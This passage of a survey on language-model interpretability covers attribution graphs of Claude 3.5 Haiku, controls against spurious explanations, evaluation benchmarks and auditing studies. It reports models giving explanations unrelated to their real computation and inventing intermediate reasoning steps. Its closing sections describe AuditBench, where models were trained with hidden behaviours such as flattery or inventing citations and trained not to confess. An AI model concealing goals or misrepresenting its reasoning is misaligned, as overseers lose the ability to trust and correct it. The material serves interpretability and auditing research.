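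The same features turned up in unexpected places. One text in the team's collection cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the correct answer, 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and when the team replaced it with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Scoring the model's answers to sums would not reveal that it uses the same features to date journal articles.

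Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer showed the same two routes as before, with no carrying. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with where the stockings lay. Haiku learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by a separate process during training. Its explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer.

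The steps a model writes before its answer can mislead too. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Experiments with hints had already shown that written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an answer, and the graph showed how the model produced the false step.

A tester who saw only Haiku's outputs would find it hard to tell its actual method from the one in its explanation. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, and Haiku would also get 85 if its estimate of the sum were below 90.

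### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues had already given a similar account of arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), after studying individual neurons in other language models. They described the models' method as a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron recognises a simple pattern, such as a number within some range or a result with a certain remainder, and raises the logits of the answers that fit. More neurons raise the logit of the right answer than of any other, so no single neuron has to find it.

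Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of pattern with their transcoder, and also identified the pairs of digits that connect patterns in the question to patterns in the answer. They agree that the model seems to use many partial rules instead of one orderly program. Almost none of the features they found represented the full answer before the last layers.

The phrase "without algorithms" is too strong, though, because a fixed set of rules that run in parallel is still an algorithm. Haiku's method also makes sense, since the last digit narrows the answer to one number in every ten, and an estimate within five of the correct answer picks out the right one. The small networks that learned modular addition also narrowed down the answer in several ways at once, by placing the numbers on several circles.

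In work that Ameisen and colleagues discuss, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent whole numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a measure of size. They proposed that the models add with a version of the Clock, the method of adding angles. The features found in Haiku could be the same mechanism described in different terms, because a feature for "ends in 5" is a pattern that repeats every 10. The match isn't complete, though. Some features that matter in Haiku respond to numbers that start with certain digits, such as 95, and a repeating pattern doesn't describe those well.

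The model's method of addition can be accurate on familiar sums and still fail on longer ones. An estimate of size that is good enough for two-digit numbers would have to be far more precise to determine the middle digits of a twenty-digit sum. The graph for 36 + 59 cannot show whether the model has another mechanism for those longer sums.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even those describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works.

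The largest gap is that a graph doesn't explain attention. It shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. In one test, Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as correct. It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, which is the main thing to explain.

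Other parts of the computation can disappear as well:

- **Error nodes.** When a request for malware used scrambled words and capitals, nearly everything at those words was error, so the team could not trace what led the model to refuse.
- **Inactive features.** Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and which familiar names suppress. If a model invents an answer because those features are off, an ordinary graph won't include them, since it shows only active features.
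- **Wrong labels.** From examples of text alone, the researchers at first took the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could test every sum, which nobody can do for a feature connected with, say, refusing a request.

The replacement model may also compute things differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. It is therefore hardest to confirm the long chains of steps, which would be the most interesting.

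A cross-layer transcoder may misrepresent how many steps a computation takes, because each feature can write to many later layers and the transcoder is trained to use few features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but gave the wrong algorithm, replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in a real model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a path seven steps long, while the cross-layer version put all of it in the first layer. The cross-layer version may have harmlessly merged repeated work, or it may have hidden a real interaction between features for Copenhagen and features for Denmark.

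Researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the AI company Goodfire, have since replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Replication makes it less likely that the findings depend on one team's code or one company's model. It gives less assurance that the replacement model matches the original, because a second team using the same kind of transcoder could get the same misleading graph.

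### Whether a short explanation can exist

Better tools might close some of these gaps, but some critics think the project is impossible in principle. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a large model may be too complex for any explanation a person could grasp. They doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into a few pages without losing important details. They compare large models to the weather and the brain, which scientists often study through large-scale patterns instead of individual parts. They also cite the field's record, including Google DeepMind's decision to put less work into sparse autoencoders after disappointing results.

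Lindsey and colleagues' own findings give this argument some support. They call the model's "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, and say only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe its mechanisms faithfully. Even two-digit addition is more complicated than the two-route account suggests. In a smaller model the team also studied, 2,931 features were prominent on those sums.

The argument is most convincing for what a model has memorised. If a model stores a million unrelated facts, a complete description of it must contain those facts in some form, so it can't be short. A general rule can be described more briefly. The account of the two routes is a few sentences long and leaves out nearly all of those features, yet it predicted what would happen when the researchers damaged one route. People who want to know how a model adds, or whether it planned a rhyme, don't need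 a description of everything else in the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right about complete explanations, but that doesn't rule out short, useful explanations of particular abilities.

Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They had concluded that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same ones, an idea known as superposition. If so, researchers have to use a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to untangle the first before studying it.

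The best-known evidence was a neuron in an early image-recognition model, Inception v1, that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. He blames most of the other confusing neurons in that model on flaws in its design and on weak tools. When he trained a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

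He makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a pole.) In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model interpretable. Many apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

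The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and readers might count all of this as one theme or three. Cammarata accepts this and offers the number only as a rough guide.

Other researchers were more skeptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Nanda also disputes Cammarata's claim.

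Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A neuron with one clear function is a variable that somebody can name. Understanding the model also requires knowing how the neurons work together, which is most of the difficulty. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLPs. Labeling each one in ten words would take 16 million words, and the labels would not describe any of the connections between neurons.

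If Cammarata is right, however, researchers could trace circuits through the model's own neurons, even if the resulting explanation was not short. They would no longer have to worry that a replacement reaches the same output by a different algorithm, but they would still have to explain attention and choose which of many thousands of connections to leave out.

Some evidence from outside Goodfire supports a modest version of his view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out single neurons in models with public weights and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering what a model writes. Single neurons therefore seem meaningful enough to use, although a trained classifier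 can find information that no single neuron holds.

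## Controls: when an explanation of the internals is wrong or not unique

Researchers who trace a language model's computation have no known correct explanation to check their results against. One way to test such methods is to try them on a machine that people designed and fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip and compared the results with how the chip works.

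### A chip that engineers already understood

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of each one at every moment. Jonas and Kording therefore had complete data and could remove any part. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviour.

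"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped some games but not others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does some small job, such as helping to add two binary digits, that this game happens to depend on. The usual reasoning about brain damage would wrongly label it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

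Other methods were little better. Jonas and Kording singled out some transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but those transistors have no direct role in setting brightness. A test of how regions of the chip influence each other found several real connections, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator (where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic) on the other registers.

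The measurements were sound, since removing the transistor did stop the game, but it would be a mistake to name the transistor after the game. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game. This is easier to arrange with a language model, as the tests of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed.

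### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis found apparent responses in parts of the salmon's brain. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and a test with a 5% false positive rate will wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 inactive volumes unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from AI research, in which a method produces a plausible explanation of a network whose weights are random.

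In its main example, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether each sentence was positive. The probe did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Reviews that contain the word "terrible" are mostly negative, and the random layers preserve enough information about the word for a probe to detect it. The probe's success therefore depends on which words the sentences contain, and doesn't show how a trained network processes them.

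The proposed control is to run the same method on B copies of the network with random weights, and to calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies for each:

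| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Layers that beat the random copies |
|---|---|---|
| whether a review is positive | BERT | none |
| each word's part of speech | BERT | the middle layers |
| the latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | the final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing on the reviews. For the place names, the random copies kept the trained model's token vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the model's "map of the world" was therefore already in its learned token vectors, and its layers added little.

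Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They judged the features with a common automated procedure, in which a language model reads texts that activate a feature and explains what the feature responds to. The model then uses this explanation to decide whether marked words in new examples activate the feature.

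For the largest model, explanations of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained version. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, where the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared. In the smallest models, explanations from the trained version scored higher than those from the random copies.

A random network still keeps different words distinct, so many of its features respond to a single word and are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but in the random copies it stayed low. The trained models had learned something that the average interpretability score missed, just as an average benchmark score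 can miss differences between models.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe can also find information that a trained network has but never uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, which is the only condition a probe checks. The network must also use that information to do its task, and the part must be able to get the property wrong. For example, if a pattern of activity that normally means "these two faces match" occurs by mistake for two different faces, the network should go on to answer as though they matched.

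Interventions can check the second, but they can mislead in both directions. When researchers remove a component that matters, other components sometimes compensate, so the output doesn't change and the component looks irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases overdetermined, because any of several pathways in the network is enough to produce the behaviour.

The opposite error is to change the output through something the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. For example, suppose an activation has only two entries. The first is 1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on real text, although later layers would change the verb if it became 1. A plural subject therefore gives (−1, 0) and a singular one gives (1, 0).

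A researcher now guesses that the network stores number along the diagonal direction (1, 1). To test this, the researcher takes the plural sentence's activation and replaces only its diagonal part with that of the singular sentence:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

On real text, the network gets no information about number from either entry. The intervention changes the second entry to 1, which activates a dormant pathway and changes the verb to the singular, so the incorrect guess seems right.

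Copying a whole activation from another run largely avoids this problem, because the network does produce that activation. But it also replaces everything else the activation contains, so it can't isolate one concept. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), defenders of the method that Makelov's group had criticised replied that its explanations still let people predict and control what the model does. That is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't show how the model produces the verbs it does.

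### 45,000 explanations of one tiny network

Even when every intervention works as intended, more than one explanation may fit the results. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search exhaustively for explanations.

Their first search started from circuits. They ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. Their second search started from algorithms. They took two different procedures for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They accepted a match only if swapping those results between runs always had the same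 effect in the network as in the procedure. They found matches for both procedures, 159 in total.

One reason for these numbers is that a neuron's activation can take a range of values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible pairs. The neuron is an OR gate if we count everything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Either label is valid as long as the rest of the circuit can be labeled consistently with it.

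When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further.

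These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Many of the 85 circuits may be a smaller circuit plus some parts it doesn't need, and a task with only four possible inputs puts few constraints on any explanation. It is more worrying that two different procedures both matched perfectly, because people usually want an explanation in order to learn which procedure the model uses.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one input, X, and two components, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone, so someone who prefers small circuits would pick one at random and leave out half of the mechanism. Further interventions can show that both components matter. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation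 with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A in the same way.

The paper builds a general proposal on this example. Researchers should say in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average, over the questions, of the error in e's answer

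If one explanation has a lower L than all the others, the evidence identifies it. If several tie for the lowest L, researchers should report them all, along with the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of inputs and interventions. Researchers can still choose questions that favour a theory they prefer, but readers can at least see the choice.

### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

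Both ways of searching rely on a mapping, which is a rule for translating the network's activations into the values in an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
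- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gets the task right.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for ordinary language models, although they note possible exceptions to the second and third.

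The theorem holds because the mapping can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. Imagine a till that stores the price of each item and adds them only at the end. Someone claims that it keeps a running subtotal, which can be read from its memory by adding up the stored prices. This rule always gives the right figure, but the rule computes the subtotal, not the till. In a network, a complicated mapping can likewise work out an algorithm's intermediate value from what a layer retains about the input, and then find an activation that will make the later layers give the required answer.

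Experiments have also found such mappings. In one task, a language model completes a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping between Pythia models and a simple algorithm that records the order of the names. They measured how often swapping the algorithm's intermediate value between two sentences had the predicted effect on the model's answer. With a flexible mapping, the figure reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

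An obvious reply is to limit the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the activations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. One reason to prefer linear mappings is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use any information that a weighted sum reveals. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes such a limit in its definition, under which a system carries out an algorithm only relative to a stated class of mappings. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised the problem decades earlier, arguing that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object carries out almost any computation.

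This reply makes the claim informative again, but it adds an assumption that may be false. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a way no linear mapping can separate, and anyone using only linear mappings would miss this mechanism. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings for the Pythia models, but admit they can't formally justify this.

Another check is to test the mapping on new data. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names it had not been trained on, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a mechanism that works for any name. Results such as the Texas and California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku are less open to the objection, because the features came from training a second network to imitate the model, not from searching for a change that would produce "Sacramento".

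### The same problem one level down

Many algorithms can produce the same score, and it now appears that many explanations can also pass the same tests on a network's internals. The second problem is milder because researchers can set any activation to any value, which gives them far more ways to tell two explanations apart than choosing inputs alone. Each added intervention can permanently rule out explanations that fitted perfectly before. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining explanations.

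Some of the remaining disagreement may not matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can use either. The argument over whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two is partly like this, because the answer depends on how much detail one includes. Disagreement does matter when two explanations predict different failures on unusual inputs, and a test can then decide between them.

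Scores have an advantage over explanations of the internals here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts a benchmark as a well-posed measurement because the question of how often a model is right on a given set of tasks has one answer.

### Standards and benchmarks for explanations

Lee and colleagues require explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judged four families of methods by these requirements. An explanation is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds in other runs and on other kinds of input, and predictive if it can be used to predict what will happen in new conditions.

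| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| attention maps | no | no | no |
| probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to base its answers on concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. No family meets all three requirements. The grades are the researchers' own judgement, and the grade for probes shows that reproducibility isn't enough, since a probe that detects sentiment in a random network may do so every time.

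Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their features can depend on the text used to find them. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also imagine a neuron in a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and sentences like those in the training data could not show which. A developer who mistook one for the other might try to correct a bias unrelated to the neuron.

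Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for the methods themselves. It uses four kinds of task: completing sentences about who gave something to whom, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. In one track, methods compete to find circuits. If m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt, measured in logits, the circuit's faithfulness is

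f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component takes its value from the altered prompt. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, then f is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes and averages its distance from 1, so a perfect method would score 0.

Circuits chosen at random scored about 0.7. The best method overall estimates each connection's importance from gradients, without testing connections one by one. It scored 0.04 or less on the sentence task in all four models, but 0.22 on the harder science questions. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a circuit they had specified, so they knew the right answer. On that network, the gradient method ranked a true connection above a false one 71% of the time, and the best method did so 81% of the time, compared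 with 50% by chance. A method can therefore be very good at finding circuits that reproduce a behaviour but still quite unreliable at identifying which connections the network uses.

In the other track, methods try to locate one intermediate value, such as the position of the right option in a list. The test is to swap this value between two prompts and check that the answer changes as predicted. On the easier science questions with Gemma 2, swaps succeeded 76% of the time, averaged over layers, when a method searched for the direction that makes them work, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 54% for features from a sparse autoencoder. The direction, neurons and features were all chosen by training on the desired answers. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, which fits Cammarata's later argument for going back to neurons.

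A low score on this track is hard to interpret. For example, no method reliably found the carried 1 in addition. Swaps were no better than chance in Gemma 2 and succeeded only 66% of the time in the best layer of Llama 3.1. The methods may have missed the carry, or the models may add without one. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying, and a method that correctly found no carry in such a model would score poorly.

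Researchers have not agreed on one set of tests. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of interpretability for AI safety, see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a framework that assesses claims about mechanisms on five dimensions. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

Some researchers would prefer to skip these questions and judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this view favorably but notes that such a test also needs controls. An explanation of a trained network should improve someone's work more than an explanation of a random network would.

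## Practical tests: what knowing the mechanism adds

Practical tests of an explanation include using it to predict which answers will be wrong and to find a behaviour that ordinary tests have missed. These tests need a simple baseline and a control, because a method that uses only inputs and outputs may work just as well.

### Predicting which answers are right

The probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens it writes can serve as a measure of its confidence. On familiar kinds of question, low confidence is a fairly good sign that an answer is wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the mechanism gives a better warning on unfamiliar kinds of question, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

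They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks for which other researchers had already identified at least part of the mechanism. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "Tom and Ann went to the shop, and Ann gave a drink to". The model stores the position of the right name, which here is first, and later uses the position to look up the name. The team's best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model did this with a new sentence:

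1. Run the model on the new sentence and note whether it answers with the first name or the second.
2. Copy the part of the activations that stores the position into a run on an old sentence, one that the model has already completed correctly.
3. Check whether the model now answers with the name in that position in the old sentence.
4. Repeat this with other old sentences. The share of successes is the score for the new answer.

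If the model reached "Tom" in the usual way, the copied position should produce the first name in nearly every old sentence. If the model reached it another way, the copied position will often fail to produce the first name, and there is less reason to trust the answer.

The researchers then altered the questions in ways that shouldn't matter but that lowered the model's accuracy, such as adding typing errors. They measured each method by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results:

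| Task | Alteration | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say whether a price is within a range | different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| complete the sentence with a name | names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| recall a fact | different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| answer a multiple-choice question | distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
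| follow an instruction | reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The probe learned to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The confidence column shows the best of four versions in each row, which favors the baseline.

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered tests. Its gain over confidence was roughly proportional to how much of the mechanism researchers knew. The gain was large for prices and names, where they know the mechanism well, and small for the multiple-choice questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except their format. On unaltered multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785).

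The method also takes about 20 times as many runs as reading off the confidence, because it involves copying into 20 old sentences, and somebody has to work out the mechanism beforehand. A fairer comparison might use those extra runs to ask the same question in several wordings and check whether the answers agree, but the main comparison doesn't include this. Because the method has to run the model on each new question, it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict which kinds of question will cause trouble.

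Some parts of the activations strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how models would classify a kind of input before looking at their answers. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string, such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every false string had neither property. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting.

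Strings such as ))(( distinguish the two rules because they have as many opening brackets as closing ones, but the nesting is wrong. All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On strings like ))((, 66 models answered "true" every time, as a model that only counts would, while 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time. Another 18 seemed to look only at the first bracket, a shortcut they didn't use on familiar strings.

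The researchers looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the models processed familiar strings. A badly nested string has at least one point by which more brackets have closed than opened. Some attention heads consistently treated such points differently from the rest of the string. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. But only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

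Li and colleagues also tried to predict the rule from a model's training settings alone: its number of layers, its number of heads and the strength of the penalty on large weights. They tested the predictions on models they had held back, and measured them by AUC:

| Evidence used | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
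| heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If somebody had already trained similar models, the settings were a better guide than the internals and required no interpretability. The internals were more useful for models with new settings, where the baseline was close to guessing.

An even easier test is to give the model a few strings like ))(( and see what it does. The researchers did this to find out which rule each model followed. Evidence from the internals would be more useful where nobody can produce the critical inputs, perhaps because the situation is too rare or too dangerous to stage. But predicting the rule from attention statistics requires training on models whose behaviour on those inputs is already known, and someone looking for heads that track nesting must already suspect the nesting rule.

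The heads were a good sign that a model followed the rule, but they were not always part of how it applied the rule. Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of nesting head then followed the rule less, as expected, but models with another type followed it more, because that type had been making them less likely to follow it. The researchers compare this to red hair, which is genetically linked to painkiller tolerance and can help predict it even if hair colour doesn't cause the tolerance.

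This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, who found that the features a model uses are the most reliable predictors. But the two groups were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues judged single answers from one model, while Li and colleagues compared many models that had gone through similar training. Among such models, a side effect of learning a rule can be as informative as the mechanism that applies the rule. It is less clear that the side effect would still be informative in a model trained differently.

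The bracket study also shows how testing an explanation by removing parts of a model can mislead. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so someone who tested only those strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Explanations can sometimes predict failures that nobody has seen yet, as Lee and colleagues hope. In an example that Li and colleagues cite, Wes Gurnee and others studied how a model counts characters in a line. They worked out from the attention patterns what should confuse the model, and constructed a "visual illusion" that did. The explanation led them to an unusual input, and finding such inputs is the hardest part for behavioural testers.

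### Searching for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have an unwanted goal or habit, and another group tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025, and three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. A game with one model and four teams shows that an audit can succeed, but it can't show how much a team's result depended on its tools rather than on skill or luck.

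*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one hidden behaviour each from a set of 14, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or opposing the regulation of AI. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

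The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. Overall success rates included these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
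| many varied prompts for writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| many varied prompts with the start of the reply supplied | 51.6% |
| transcripts from a ready-made set of tests | 30.9% |
| steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only text. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% on models trained with conversations, and the tools often made the agent worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

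Questioning the model clearly worked better here than looking inside it, but some of the advantage may come from the variety of the questions. When the agent had to write its own prompts one at a time for the three best tools, they did no better than ordinary chat. The gain came when another model generated many different prompts at once. The tools for reading activations ran on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so they had fewer chances to catch a behaviour that appears only in certain situations.

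The results also depended on how the models learned their behaviour. Asking for continuations of a text succeeded in 86.6% of audits on the easiest models, but these had trained on documents about their own behaviour and may have been reproducing similar ones. A model that learned a bad behaviour by accident would have no such documents to reproduce. The gain was much smaller on models trained with conversations, and it largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession.

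Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. In some cases the agent rarely used the tool, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or didn't reach the right guess from what it found. When an audit fails for one of these reasons, we learn little about whether the information was there. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same activations, though it might also ask better questions.

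Newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders, have done better. These autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences, which are easier for an agent to use than a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that agents with this tool beat the baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

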